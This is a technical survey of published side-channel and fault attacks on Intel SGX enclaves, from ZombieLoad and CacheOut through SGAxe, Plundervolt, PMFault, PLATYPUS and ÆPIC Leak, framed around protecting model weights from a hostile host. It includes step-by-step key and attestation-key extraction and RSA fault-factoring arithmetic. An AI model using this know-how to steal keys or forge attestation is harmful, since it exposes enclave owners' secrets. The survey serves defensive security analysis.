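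| SgxPectre (2018) | Chosen data, including sealing and attestation keys | Host control | Yes, but most SGX runtimes contained suitable code | SGX processors vulnerable to Spectre; the attack worked without Intel's Spectre microcode | Microcode and a new developer kit; in March 2018, a host could still remove the microcode without the enclave noticing |
| Foreshadow (2018) | All memory, including sealing and attestation keys | User process for secrets the enclave had just used; host control for all memory | No | Core processors with SGX (Skylake and Kaby Lake), but not Atom; patches for Meltdown and Spectre did not help, and no specific fix existed yet | L1 flush, TCB recovery, hyperthreading status in keys and quotes, new silicon; possible attacks from the same core if hyperthreading stayed on |

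## SGAxe and other leaks from the processor's internal buffers (2019 to 2020)

Intel's microcode fix for Foreshadow emptied the L1 cache whenever the processor left an enclave. But a processor core also holds unencrypted data outside its caches. When a program reads data that isn't in the L1 cache, the core fetches it through a line fill buffer, a small holding area between the L1 cache and the larger, slower L2 cache. These Intel cores had 12 line fill buffers, each holding one 64-byte cache line. The two hyperthreads on a core share the buffers, and the core doesn't check which program the data in them belongs to.

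Emptying the L1 cache does not remove data from these buffers. In *ZombieLoad*, Schwarz, Van Bulck and colleagues (2019) report that they sent Intel a working example of such a leak in March 2018 and in May attributed it to the fill buffers, before Foreshadow became public.

### RIDL and ZombieLoad

RIDL and ZombieLoad, two attacks from 2019, read these leftovers. The attacker's program issues a load that the processor can't complete normally, such as one that causes a fault or needs a microcode routine. Before the processor retries the load, it may briefly supply data that an earlier load left in a fill buffer. The attacker's program then recovers the stale byte through cache timing, as in Meltdown.

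Unlike a Foreshadow attacker, who could choose the address to read, a ZombieLoad attacker can choose only a position within the 64-byte cache line and gets whatever data the core happens to be handling. According to *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX*, RIDL misses data already in the L1 cache, while ZombieLoad can pick it up. Schwarz and colleagues could not fully explain why. In one test, they kept the secret in the L1 cache so that reading it should not have involved a fill buffer, but it still leaked at kilobytes per second.

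The fastest variant reached 7.73 kilobytes per second, with about 76% of the readings correct. The target in that test was a program that read one fixed value repeatedly, which is much easier to sample than an enclave that uses a key once and erases it.

A host attacker can make an enclave behave almost like that program. Schwarz and colleagues used SGX-Step to advance the enclave to the point where a key sat in a register, then kept interrupting it before the next instruction could finish. Each time the enclave resumed, the processor reloaded the saved registers, including the key, from memory, so they could take as many samples as they needed. To put the bytes in order and discard noise, they leaked extra bytes made of bits from two neighbouring key bytes, and kept only the candidates that matched these.

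They tried this on a Core i7-7700 desktop processor with the Foreshadow patch, using 100 random 16-byte keys. In 30 cases they narrowed the whole key down to a set of candidates, typically a few hundred, that could be tested in moments. In 31 cases they got part of the key, on average 10 bytes, and in the other 39 they got nothing and would have had to repeat the attack. They also recovered the sealing key from a copy of Intel's quoting enclave signed with debug keys. They had not yet done this with the version that Intel signs, but believed they had shown every step needed to do so.

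Outside SGX, Schwarz and colleagues recovered an AES key from a program that used Intel's constant-time AES instructions. They did this by capturing the key as the program loaded it from memory, which took under 10 seconds on average.

### The first fixes and the TSX loophole

Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling Advisory* (INTEL-SA-00233), published on 14 May 2019, rated the flaws as medium severity and announced microcode updates. The updates changed an old instruction, VERW, so that it overwrites the leaking buffers. Operating systems began to run VERW whenever the processor switched from one program to another.

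Overwriting the buffers at a switch doesn't help while an enclave is running, because a program on the other hyperthread can sample them at the same time. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that the only workaround was to clear the buffers and also turn hyperthreading off. According to the survey of SGX attacks by van Schaik and colleagues, an affected machine must have hyperthreading off to reach fully trusted status in attestation.

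Newer processors had hardware protection, and the first version of ZombieLoad failed on the three newest generations tested. In November 2019, however, Intel disclosed a variant that worked on them. It uses TSX, a feature that lets a program group memory operations so that either all take effect or none do. If the attacker makes the processor cancel such a group partway through, a load inside it may receive stale data from a fill buffer.

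Intel's microcode for this variant let operating systems switch TSX off on recent processors. A hostile operating system can switch it back on, so for SGX Intel also made the processor cancel TSX operations on one hyperthread while the other is running an enclave.

### CacheOut: choosing what to leak

van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020), in *CacheOut*, found a way around both the overwriting and the TSX measure. When the L1 cache needs room, the core evicts older data from it. If a program has modified that data, the core has to write it back to the L2 cache, and on the way it sometimes passes through a fill buffer. Intel had not documented this path. An attacker can therefore wait until the processor has overwritten the buffers, and then push fresh secrets into them.

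The attacker can also choose which secrets to push into the fill buffer. The L1 cache has 64 sets of eight lines, and part of a memory address determines which set the data goes into. By loading eight lines of his own into a set, he forces the victim's data out into the fill buffer, which he then reads with the TSX variant. Earlier TSX attacks could reach only the first 8 bytes of each line, but van Schaik and colleagues found that extra load instructions placed after the leaking one shift the position it reads from. This let them pick any byte in the L1 cache by its position within a 4-kilobyte page.

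Against an enclave, the attacker can also choose the page, by moving it out of enclave memory and back in. As with Foreshadow, this works even when the enclave isn't running. Van Schaik and colleagues moved the page to a new physical location each time, which filled the L1 cache with decrypted copies and made a successful eviction more likely.

The test machine was a laptop running Intel's latest microcode on a Core i7-8665U, a Whiskey Lake processor with hardware protection against Foreshadow and the original RIDL and ZombieLoad. Cancelling TSX operations while the enclave ran did not stop the attack, probably because the enclave's data was still in the L1 cache when TSX started working again. The microcode fix for Foreshadow would have emptied the cache by then, but Whiskey Lake has its fix in the silicon, which may be why the processor did not empty it.

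The attack was slow and noisy. Van Schaik and colleagues put a small picture of the *Mona Lisa* in an enclave and spent 496 seconds on each 4,096-byte page. A single run recovered 36% of the image data on average, and five runs together recovered 71%. They report a leak rate of 24.54 bytes per second, but recovering 36% of a page in 496 seconds is only about 3 bytes per second. Between ordinary programs, CacheOut reached a peak rate of 2.85 kibibytes per second.

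A key is much less data to extract than a picture. SGAxe took about a minute and a half to extract a sealing key from a copy of the quoting enclave that the researchers had signed themselves, plus 5 seconds to test the remaining candidates.

The attackers also stole a neural network, though not from an enclave. An ordinary program repeatedly used the network, which had 376 weights totaling 1,504 bytes, to guess the language of a text. An attacker on the same core recovered about 95% of the weights correctly in 40 seconds on average. An attack between two virtual machines took a little over six minutes and recovered 94% correctly. The attackers needed control over the position of the data they leaked, because they couldn't match unordered weights to the network's connections. They had also worked out beforehand where the program stored its weights, and they filtered out noise by assuming that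 most weights are small.

Intel (2020) disclosed the CacheOut flaw on 27 January, before it had a fix, under the name L1D Eviction Sampling and the number INTEL-SA-00329. The microcode update, planned for 9 June and since published, changes internal timing so that evicted data no longer leaks. Intel knew of no attacks outside the laboratory and rated the flaw medium (6.5 out of 10), noting that an attacker needs authenticated local access. That requirement is a real obstacle in an ordinary office, but an enclave's host has such access by definition.

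### SGAxe, step by step

The laptop in the CacheOut experiments could not pass attestation because its built-in graphics processor had a separate flaw that exposed enclave data. The experiments therefore did not show whether the attack would work on a machine that Intel still trusted. *SGAxe*, a follow-up by members of the same team, resolved this question using a desktop.

The machine had a Core i9-9900K, a Coffee Lake Refresh processor, with the newest microcode and Intel quoting enclave. The researchers replaced the built-in graphics with a separate card and turned on the other protections Intel required. They left hyperthreading on, which Intel considered safe on this processor, and switched TSX back on, which Intel considered safe because of the measure described above. Intel's attestation service rated the machine "TRUSTED".

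1. The researchers studied the quoting enclave. They removed Intel's signature from a copy, signed the copy themselves and ran it in a debugger with dummy data to find the functions that handle the sealing key.
2. They ran the genuine enclave and made chosen pages of its code unavailable, as in page-fault tracking, so that it stopped at the right moment. The enclave erases the sealing key soon after using it, but it must first expand the key into a series of round keys for AES. The researchers stopped it just after this expansion and never let it continue.
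3. They moved the page with the round keys out of enclave memory and back in, over and over, while a program on the other hyperthread read it with CacheOut. They did this in five separate runs. On average, 148.6 of the 176 bytes they wanted were correct, or about 84%.
4. They corrected the errors. AES computes each byte of a round key from two earlier bytes, so a wrong byte usually contradicts its neighbours, and any complete round key is enough to work out the original key. An ordinary laptop found the sealing key within seconds.
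5. With the sealing key, they decrypted the file in which the quoting enclave stores the machine's attestation key. The file's authentication code confirmed that they had the right key.
6. They built a modified quoting enclave that signs any report without checking it.

As a demonstration, the researchers signed a quote whose measurement field contained the words "This enclave should not be trusted". Intel's service checked the signature and returned "OK". They also made the Whiskey Lake laptop, which could not legitimately pass attestation, pass as the desktop.

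Another of Intel's defences made it easier to stop the enclave in step 2. Intel had recently hardened the quoting enclave against Load Value Injection, an attack that feeds false values to an enclave. In the hardened version, functions returned through a shared routine instead of directly. The researchers could make that routine's memory page unavailable, which halted the enclave exactly when the key expansion finished.

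Even without forging a quote, an attacker could have recovered the file key for a model's weights if the enclave used AES to decrypt them. The enclave would have had to expand that key in the same way, which would have given the attacker the same redundancy for correcting errors. The weights themselves have no such redundancy, so errors in them could not be corrected this way.

SGAxe points out that Intel did not recommend EPID's fully anonymous mode by default. In the other mode, a verifier can tell when many supposed machines share one key, which limits the damage a stolen key can do. This check doesn't expose an attacker who uses the key to imitate a single machine.

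### CrossTalk: leaks between cores

The earlier attacks all required the attacker to run code on the same core as the enclave. A model's owner could hope to keep others off that core by requiring hyperthreading to be off. CrossTalk (2020) showed that some especially sensitive data could leak to a program on a different core.

A few instructions fetch their results from parts of the processor that all cores share. They include RDRAND, which supplies random numbers, and EGETKEY, which an enclave uses to get its sealing key. The results pass through a buffer that the cores also share, and an attacker on another core can sample what remains in it. According to a survey by van Schaik and colleagues, the CrossTalk attack recovered a private signing key from an enclave by reading the enclave's random numbers, and it can also leak sealing keys, and through them attestation keys.

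In the ECDSA signature scheme, a leaked random number can reveal the private key. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer picks a secret random number k and computes s = (z + r·d) / k, where z is a hash of the message, d is the private key, and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who has the signature and the message and learns k can solve for the key: d = (s·k − z) / r.

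CrossTalk doesn't expose general enclave memory, so an attacker could not use it to read the weights directly. He would go after the keys.

Intel published its advisory, INTEL-SA-00320, on 9 June 2020, the date it had also set for the CacheOut fix. It called the flaw Special Register Buffer Data Sampling and rated its severity 6.5. The microcode update lets only one core at a time use the shared buffer for these instructions and clears the buffer afterwards.

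### Load Value Injection

Load Value Injection (LVI) reverses the direction of these leaks. The attacker puts a value into one of the buffers and makes a load inside the enclave fail. Until the processor detects the failure, the enclave's code continues with the attacker's value.

Suppose the enclave fetches an address from memory, reads the byte stored there, and uses that byte to look up an entry in a table. The attacker fills the buffer with the address of a secret and disturbs the first fetch, which he can do because he controls the page tables. The enclave briefly reads the secret and looks up the matching table entry, which leaves a trace in the cache that the attacker can find.

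Like SgxPectre, LVI needs a suitable piece of code in the enclave. But LVI can start from an ordinary load instead of the mispredicted jump that SgxPectre relies on, and programs contain many loads.

Intel disclosed LVI on 10 March 2020 in INTEL-SA-00334 and rated its severity 5.6. Its main mitigation was a change to the compilers that developers use to build enclaves. The compiler inserts LFENCE, an instruction that makes the processor wait until earlier loads have finished, so that no later instruction can act on a false value. This slows the program because processors get part of their speed from working on many loads at once. The slowdown depends on how often a program reads memory, and a language model reads its weights from memory for every token it produces. The model's owner should therefore measure the slowdown on the actual model before relying on this defence.

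Microcode that clears the buffers before an enclave starts may block some forms of LVI as a side effect. Van Schaik and colleagues caution in their survey that developers can't count on this without an official statement from Intel.

LVI also made attestation harder to interpret. Intel's service cannot detect whether a developer used the new compiler, so version 4 of its interface returned "SW_HARDENING_NEEDED" for nearly every Intel machine then available, while version 3 still returned "OK". SGAxe reports that the messaging service Signal, which used SGX to protect its users' contact lists, treated the two results as equivalent. An owner who compiles the enclave personally can confirm that the new compiler was used, because the measurement in the quote identifies the exact build.

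### Which processors were immune

Skylake, Kaby Lake and the original Coffee Lake had no hardware protection against any of these attacks. Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake blocked the original form of ZombieLoad but not the TSX variant or CacheOut. In the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, Comet Lake (2020) is the first generation immune to both, and Ice Lake is the first also immune to CrossTalk.

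The first Xeons with Scalable SGX also belong to the Ice Lake generation. The survey's example of that generation is a laptop chip, so an owner should still look up the exact server model in Intel's lists. A processor immune to these leaks may still be vulnerable to later ones. In August 2023, Intel's *2023.3 IPU* (2023) announced firmware updates for Downfall, which leaks data from the processor's vector units. Intel has since described another flaw, CVE-2026-20917, in which some processors forward the wrong data during transient execution and may expose it to an attacker who controls the host.

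### Entries for the record

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted | Access needed | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Intel's response; what stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDL and ZombieLoad (2019) | Data in transit; ZombieLoad obtained a sealing key from a debug version of the quoting enclave | Host control to target a particular enclave secret | No, but the enclave had to be loading the secret | Skylake to Coffee Lake, and two later generations through TSX; ZombieLoad worked despite the Foreshadow patch | INTEL-SA-00233 (14 May 2019), microcode that overwrites buffers; leaks to the other hyperthread, and CacheOut |
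| CacheOut (2020) | All memory | Host control | No | Skylake to Whiskey Lake; yes | INTEL-SA-00329 (27 January 2020), microcode planned for 9 June; enclaves exposed until then |
| SGAxe (2020) | Attestation key | Host control | No | Shown on a Core i9-9900K; yes, and rated "TRUSTED" | Same microcode as for CacheOut; a key stolen earlier works until Intel revokes it or verifiers stop accepting it |
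| CrossTalk (2020) | Chosen data: random numbers and sealing keys | A program on any core of the same processor | Only on its use of certain instructions | Skylake to Comet Lake; turning hyperthreading off did not help | INTEL-SA-00320 (9 June 2020), microcode that clears the shared buffer |
| Load Value Injection (2020) | Chosen data, depending on the code available | Host control | Yes | Nearly all Intel processors available in 2020 | INTEL-SA-00334 (10 March 2020), compiler changes; Intel can't verify that an enclave uses them |

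## Plundervolt and attacks through voltage and power

Plundervolt, published in December 2019, makes an enclave's arithmetic produce wrong results, which the processor keeps. Load Value Injection also makes an enclave work with false values, but only until the processor detects the failed load and discards the results.

A processor's voltage must be high enough for its clock frequency. In every clock cycle, signals pass through chains of transistors and must settle before the next cycle begins. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the voltage drops and the frequency doesn't, signals in the longest chains may arrive too late, causing the processor to store a wrong bit.

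Intel Core processors have an undocumented control register, 0x150, that lets the operating system shift the core voltage in steps of about one millivolt. Lowering the voltage reduces heat and power consumption. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used the register to attack enclaves. The attacker fixes the frequency, then lowers the voltage a millivolt at a time until a test calculation goes wrong, usually after a drop of 100 to 260 millivolts. The attacker then applies that drop just before calling the enclave and reverses it afterwards.

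The range of voltages that causes errors without crashing the machine is narrow. On one Core i3-7100U, a multiplication repeated 100 million times produced an error at 131 millivolts below normal. With only 100,000 repetitions, the machine crashed at 161 millivolts below normal before any error appeared. Chips of the same model behaved differently, and so did the same chip at different temperatures, so an attacker has to calibrate each machine. An attacker who controls the host can tolerate some crashes while calibrating.

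Multiplications and Intel's AES instructions failed in these tests, probably because their circuits are longer than those for additions and shifts, which never failed. Repeating a multiplication often gave the same wrong answer. SGX's memory encryption doesn't protect against these errors because they occur inside the processor, before the result reaches memory. The processor then encrypts the wrong result and adds a valid check value.

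Two other teams found the same weakness, and their attacks are called V0LTpwn and VoltJockey. *V0LTpwn* (2019) also reports faults inside enclaves, and describes running a heavy load on the other hyperthread to raise the temperature and make errors more likely. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) lists both attacks and Plundervolt under one entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2019-11157.

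### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who learns one of the primes can work out the private key. To sign a message x, the signer computes y = x^d mod n, where d is the private exponent and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Most software saves time by doing this calculation with much smaller numbers, once modulo p and once modulo q, and combining the results using the Chinese remainder theorem.

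Suppose the attacker causes an error in the modulo-p half only. The faulty signature y′ still agrees with the correct signature y modulo q, but not modulo p. The difference y − y′ is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, and so

q = gcd(y − y′, n),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

For a small example, let p = 5 and q = 11, so n = 55, with public exponent e = 3 and private exponent d = 27. For the message 2, the correct signature is 3 modulo 5 and 7 modulo 11, which makes it 18, the only number below 55 that fits both. If a fault turns the 3 into a 0, the combined result is 40. The difference between 40 and 18 is 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 55 is 11, one of the secret primes.

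The attacker doesn't need the correct signature. Raising a valid signature to the public exponent gives back the message, so he can compute gcd(y′^e − x, n) instead. In the example, 40³ leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 55. Subtracting the message, 2, gives 33, and the greatest common divisor of 33 and 55 is again 11. Computers find greatest common divisors almost instantly even for numbers hundreds of digits long, but factoring an n of that size directly would be infeasible.

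Murdock and colleagues failed at first because the voltage stayed low for the whole calculation, which probably corrupted both halves. They then added a second thread that restored the voltage a third of the way through. With that change, they recovered the full private key from a single faulty signature produced by the enclave.

The defence is to check each signature with the public key before releasing it, which takes little computation. Some libraries do this by default. Intel could not easily add the check to its developer kit, because the kit's functions for private-key operations did not receive the public key.

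### AES keys and wrong addresses

AES with a 128-bit key encrypts each block in ten rounds. If one bit flips in the eighth round, the error spreads in a pattern that depends on the key. An attacker who has the correct and faulty ciphertexts for the same input can use this pattern to narrow the key to a short list, which had 595 candidates in one example. Murdock and colleagues needed about five attempts on average to cause a fault in the eighth round. The attack, including the computation, took a couple of minutes. The enclave used Intel's constant-time AES instructions, which don't protect against faults.

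Murdock and colleagues also caused errors in the instructions that derive sealing keys and produce attestation reports. By themselves, these errors only make attestation fail. The researchers left open whether wrongly derived keys might reveal something about the processor's master secret.

Ordinary code without bugs was vulnerable too. To find an entry in an array, a program often multiplies the entry's position by its size. If the product is wrong, the program uses the wrong address. Murdock and colleagues built an enclave that looked up approved software authors in a list of about 530,000 entries. A faulty multiplication produced a large negative number, so the enclave looked for the entry outside its memory. The researchers had placed a forged entry there, and the enclave accepted it. The attack almost always succeeded within 100 calls, but the researchers had made the enclave disclose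 its position in the list, which a real attacker would have to learn through a side channel.

In slides also titled *Plundervolt*, Murdock (2020) points out that the same kind of error can make an enclave write secrets into unprotected memory. An attacker could get model weights this way without first extracting a key.

### Intel closes the software interface

Intel treated Plundervolt as a vulnerability in SGX. The researchers reported it to Intel on 7 June 2019, and Intel released fixes in December (The Hacker News, 2019). An update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, disables the voltage interface. Because the BIOS is outside the trusted computing base (TCB), Intel also issued microcode that includes the interface's state in attestation, and started a TCB recovery with new keys. If the interface is enabled, Intel's attestation service returns "CONFIGURATION NEEDED".

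The service gives the same answer for other settings, including hyperthreading. If the owner of the weights accepts this answer without finding out the reason for it, the host may still be able to lower the machine's voltage. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) found that two of its three test systems still allowed undervolting after all available updates, including the newest BIOS.

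Murdock and colleagues believed that every Core processor with SGX from Skylake onward was affected. The one Xeon they tried did not respond to the register, but it also lacked SGX, so their experiments provide little evidence about servers.

### Two other routes to the voltage regulator

On these systems, a separate chip on the motherboard, the voltage regulator, supplies the processor's voltage. The processor sends requests to the regulator over a small set of wires, without authentication. VoltPillager is a circuit board, costing about $30 to build, that an attacker with physical access connects to two of those wires to send other voltage commands to the regulator.

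Chen and colleagues used it to recover an RSA key from an enclave on a machine whose software interface was closed. They also attacked an unmodified sample enclave from Microsoft's Open Enclave kit, which encrypts files with AES. They chose the input so that the enclave encrypted the same block repeatedly, which gave them the pairs of correct and faulty outputs they needed. Inducing a fault took less than 15 seconds, and computing the key took about two minutes on a 16-core processor.

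The hardware also allowed shorter voltage drops with better timing, which revealed a new kind of error. A write to memory takes effect slightly late, and the next instruction still reads the old value. In one test, this error made a program skip a length check and write past the intended end of a block of data.

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Intel on 13 March 2020. Intel replied on 5 May that opening the case was "out of scope for SGX threat model" and that it would not address the issue further. Intel generally excludes such physical attacks from that model.

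PMFault reached the voltage regulator without anyone opening the server's case. Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart or repair the machine. On the Supermicro X11SSL-CF board that Chen and Oswald examined, this controller could also send commands to the regulator. An attacker with administrator rights on the main processor could make the controller send such commands without knowing its password.

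In 253 automated tests over 545 minutes, Chen and Oswald caused faults in 194 and recovered an RSA key from an enclave in 66, an average of one recovery in under nine minutes. They could also raise the voltage to 2.84 volts, above the processor's limit of 1.52, and permanently destroyed two processors by doing so. An attacker who controls the host could use overvolting for sabotage or blackmail, but it would not reveal the weights.

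Intel's Plundervolt fix doesn't prevent PMFault, because the attack doesn't use register 0x150. SGX attestation also can't check the management controller, which has its own firmware on a separate memory chip. Intel considered the report only in relation to its own server boards, found that they were not vulnerable, and did not comment on the consequences for SGX. Supermicro acknowledged the problem and was looking into fixes. It said its next generation of boards blocked the attack by verifying the controller's firmware and filtering voltage commands.

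Chen and Oswald tested a Xeon E3, a small server chip with the earlier form of SGX, so their result does not show that Scalable SGX has the same problem. The owner of the weights still has a reason to ask which motherboard and controller firmware the host uses. The quote doesn't contain this information, so the owner will have to rely on the host's answer or an inspection.

### PLATYPUS: reading keys from the power meter

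Intel processors also measure their own energy use, and until late 2020 any program on Linux could read these measurements. In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues used them to recover keys from enclaves. Unlike Plundervolt, the attack does not change the enclave's calculations.

Switching a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes a little energy, so a processor's energy use depends slightly on the data it handles. The meter updates at most once every 50 microseconds, which is much too slow to measure a single encryption. The researchers therefore measured the total energy for about 16 million AES blocks at a time and repeated this for many different inputs.

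To find one byte of the last round key, the attacker tries all 256 possible values. For each value, they calculate how many bits would have changed in the final round for every input, then check how closely these predictions correlate with the energy readings. The correct value gives the highest correlation, though even that is tiny. Lipp and colleagues put the noise level at 4/√N for N measurements, or about 0.0028 for two million. The final-round leak had a correlation of about 0.018, which was enough to recover all 16 bytes.

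These measurements took 26 hours on a Xeon E3-1240 v5 with very little noise. Under more realistic conditions, the correlation fell to about 0.005, and the researchers needed 16 million measurements over 277 hours. They recovered 12 of the 16 bytes directly and could have found the other four by trying every combination. SecurityWeek notes that the target program has to keep running the whole time.

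A host attacker can learn more from the meter by controlling the enclave's progress. Lipp and colleagues used SGX-Step, as in the ZombieLoad attack, to hold the enclave at an instruction that depended on a key bit until the meter had a usable reading. They recovered an RSA key from the mbed TLS library in 100 minutes. The test key had a 512-bit modulus, much smaller than keys in normal use, and the library was set to process one key bit at a time. They could not get the AES attack to work with this method.

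Lipp and colleagues reported their findings to Intel on 16 November 2019, under an embargo that lasted until 10 November 2020. Intel treated the problem as a vulnerability and released microcode that, when SGX is enabled, makes it harder to distinguish runs of the same instruction on different data. A Linux update also stopped ordinary programs from reading the meter, but an attacker who controls the host can still read it. As Lipp and colleagues describe it, the microcode does not address differences between instructions, which the attack on mbed TLS relied on. Constant-time code would avoid that remaining leak.

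### Weights instead of keys

Power readings reveal very little about weights directly. In one experiment, Lipp and colleagues spent 627 hours measuring power while repeatedly loading a single byte, covering every possible value. The readings indicated roughly how many of the byte's eight bits were 1, and whether the highest bit was 1. If four bits are 1, including the highest, the byte could still have any of 35 values. On another processor, the general trend appeared after five minutes, but even that is far too slow for billions of weights.

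The file key is a better target for power analysis, because the attacker already has the encrypted file and may get the enclave to decrypt it many times. But the 26-hour experiment encrypted more than 500 terabytes of data. If an enclave decrypts one terabyte of weights each time it starts, the host would have to restart it about 500 times to process that much. The host could do this, but the owner would notice if the enclave had to request the file key at each start. If the enclave keeps the file key in sealed storage, the owner loses this warning.

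Fault attacks on AES are much faster, but the published ones compare correct and faulty outputs. An enclave that decrypts weights and keeps them inside does not give the attacker those outputs. It would be more exposed if it encrypted outgoing data with the same key, or if it signed messages with RSA without checking the signatures.

If an enclave copies decrypted weights into a large array and calculates each destination address by multiplication, a fault might send some of the weights to memory that the host can read. In Murdock and colleagues' experiments, reliable address faults required array positions above 65,536 and entry sizes that were not a power of two. The size condition arises because compilers usually replace multiplication by a power of two with a shift. Arrays in a large model can easily be long enough, but whether their entry sizes meet the second condition depends on the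 software. None of these papers includes a test of the attack on a language model.

The host could also use faults to make the model's answers unreliable without learning any weights, since running a neural network consists largely of multiplications. Repeating calculations and comparing the results would catch many such errors, but Murdock and colleagues warn that protecting every vulnerable multiplication in machine-learning code would slow it down significantly. Such checks would be more practical in the small part of the code that handles keys and decides where to write decrypted data.

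### Entries for the record

| Attack and year | What the attacker extracted | Access needed | Relied on the victim's code? | Processors affected; fully patched? | Intel's response; what stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt (2019); V0LTpwn and VoltJockey used the same interface | Chosen data: RSA and AES keys; faults could also make an enclave write secrets outside | Host control | Yes | Core processors with SGX from Skylake; no fix existed yet | Treated as a vulnerability: BIOS and microcode updates, TCB recovery; other routes to the regulator |
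| PLATYPUS (2020) | Chosen data: AES and RSA keys | User process for AES; host control for RSA | Yes | Keys recovered on Xeon E3 (Skylake); no fix existed yet | Treated as a vulnerability: microcode that hides differences in data; differences between instructions |
| VoltPillager (2020) | Chosen data: RSA and AES keys | Physical | Yes | Shown on 7th- and 9th-generation Core; yes | "Out of scope"; no fix |
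| PMFault (2023) | Chosen data: RSA keys | Host control, on a vulnerable motherboard | Yes | Shown on a Xeon E3-1220 v6; worked despite the Plundervolt fix | Intel found its own boards not vulnerable and did not comment on SGX; attestation can't check the management controller |

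## ÆPIC Leak and Downfall: breaks on recent server processors

The enclave attacks up to this point ran on laptop and desktop processors or on small Xeons with the earlier form of SGX, so they provide little evidence about the Ice Lake Xeons of 2021, the first processors with Scalable SGX. Ice Lake had hardware fixes for Foreshadow, ZombieLoad and similar leaks, but ÆPIC Leak (2022) and Downfall (2023) still affected it.

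### Stale data in the interrupt controller

Each processor core has an interrupt controller, the local APIC, which receives signals such as timer ticks and passes them to the core. The operating system controls it through registers that appear as a 4-kilobyte page of memory. Each register takes up four bytes of a 16-byte block. The other 12 bytes belong to no register, and Intel tells programmers in its manual not to access them because the result is undefined.

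On most processors, reading these bytes returns all zeros or all ones, or hangs the machine. In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues report that on Ice Lake such a read returns data that recently passed between the L2 cache and the larger last-level cache, which can include unencrypted enclave data. They traced the leak to the superqueue, a buffer between the two caches, by ruling out the other parts of the memory system. For example, the data still leaked after they emptied the L1 cache and the fill buffers. The interrupt controller apparently sends its replies through the superqueue and overwrites only the four valid bytes, leaving old data in the other 12.

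The researchers found the flaw through a systematic search. They sorted known processor bugs by cause and noticed that one cause, storage that the processor fails to clear before use, had until then led only to transient execution attacks such as CrossTalk. They then scanned the whole address range reserved for devices while a second program filled the core's buffers with known values. Each scan took three to four hours.

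ÆPIC Leak is an architectural bug, meaning that ordinary software can see the wrong result. A normal load instruction finishes without an error and puts the stale data in a register, where the attacker's program can read it. Unlike Meltdown, the attack doesn't use transient execution or cache timing, so defences against those techniques don't help.

The attacker needs control of the host, because only the operating system or hypervisor can reach the interrupt controller's page. A customer who rents a virtual machine gets a virtual controller, and none of the hypervisors that Borrello and colleagues examined gave access to the real one. They therefore say on their website that people who don't use SGX need not worry. An administrator can already read everything on a machine except the contents of enclaves, so the flaw gives him access only to those.

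### Bringing enclave data to the leak

By default, the attacker has no more choice of data than in ZombieLoad. Borrello and colleagues developed two techniques for choosing the data.

The first, Enclave Shaking, repeatedly swaps an enclave page using the same method as Foreshadow and CacheOut. Each swap sends the page's unencrypted contents through the superqueue.

The second, Cache Line Freezing, selects a line within that page. A program on the other hyperthread keeps reading zero-filled memory at the same page offset as the target line. The researchers suspect that the processor handles all-zero lines with a shortcut that keeps the superqueue entry busy without overwriting its contents, so the enclave's data stays there longer. With hyperthreading off, the program and the enclave have to take turns on the core, and the technique works less well.

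The attacker also picks up unrelated data, mostly from the operating system. To remove it, he reads the same position for a different enclave page and discards the values that appear equally often for both pages. The most frequent remaining value is probably correct.

With 2,000 repetitions per cache line, the attack leaked 334.8 bytes per second with 92.2% accuracy. If that rate includes errors, the attack leaked about 309 correct bytes per second. With 200 repetitions, the rate rose to 1.76 kilobytes per second and the accuracy fell to 84%.

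This method leaks only 37.5% of each page. The controller's registers hide the first four bytes of every 16, and every second cache line does not leak. A copy of a model's weights obtained this way would have regular gaps.

An attacker could fill some of the gaps by interrupting the enclave and applying the same techniques to its saved registers. A common memory-copying routine moves data through a register whose upper half leaks, so single-stepping the routine would reveal half of everything it copies. This would be extremely slow for billions of weights but much faster for a key, which is short.

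### Keys stolen in seconds

Borrello and colleagues stole AES keys from an enclave that used Intel's own cryptographic library and its constant-time AES instructions. They stopped the enclave while the key was in a register, which gave them 96 of the key's 128 bits. The other 32 bits leaked in a second function. An attacker could also find them by trying every combination, which takes at most 10.7 seconds on a desktop processor. In a test, the attack succeeded on the first run for 94 of 100 random keys and took 1.35 seconds on average.

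Recovering RSA keys took longer. For 1,024-bit keys, the researchers recovered at least one of the secret numbers in 72 of 100 runs, in about 82 seconds on average. Any one of these numbers is enough to work out the whole private key. If an attempt fails, an attacker can usually restart the enclave and try again.

They also modified the unprotected service that calls Intel's genuine quoting enclave and extracted the enclave's sealing key. As in SGAxe, this gave them the machine's EPID attestation key.

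All these results come from a Core i5-1035G1, a laptop version of Ice Lake. The researchers confirmed the flaw on a server processor, the Xeon Platinum 8375C, but reported no key extractions from it. The two processors share a core design, so the attack probably works on the server too, though perhaps at a different speed. But server attestation uses different keys, so stealing an EPID key from a laptop doesn't directly show that a server quote can be forged.

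### Intel's fix for ÆPIC Leak

Borrello and colleagues reported the flaw to Intel on 8 December 2021. Intel published advisory INTEL-SA-00657, *2022.2 IPU* (2022), on 9 August 2022 and rated the flaw medium (6.0 out of 10). It released microcode, updated its SGX developer kit and planned a TCB recovery. The advisory also mentions a known problem with installing the patch on Ice Lake Xeons, for which Intel offered a workaround. The recovery took long enough that researchers could use the flaw to break Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX for privacy.

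Intel's advisory gives no figure for the slowdown. The researchers' preferred fix would cause no slowdown. It forces the interrupt controller into a newer mode, x2APIC, in which the leaking memory page no longer exists. A hostile host could switch an ordinary setting back to the older mode, so either the microcode would have to enforce x2APIC or attestation would have to report which mode is in use. Emptying every cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave would also work if hyperthreading were off, but it took about 322,000 cycles each time.

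As a software defense, Borrello and colleagues proposed storing secrets only in the four bytes of every 16 that don't leak. This is practical for a key, but storing weights this way would take four times as much memory, and an attacker could still capture data in the registers.

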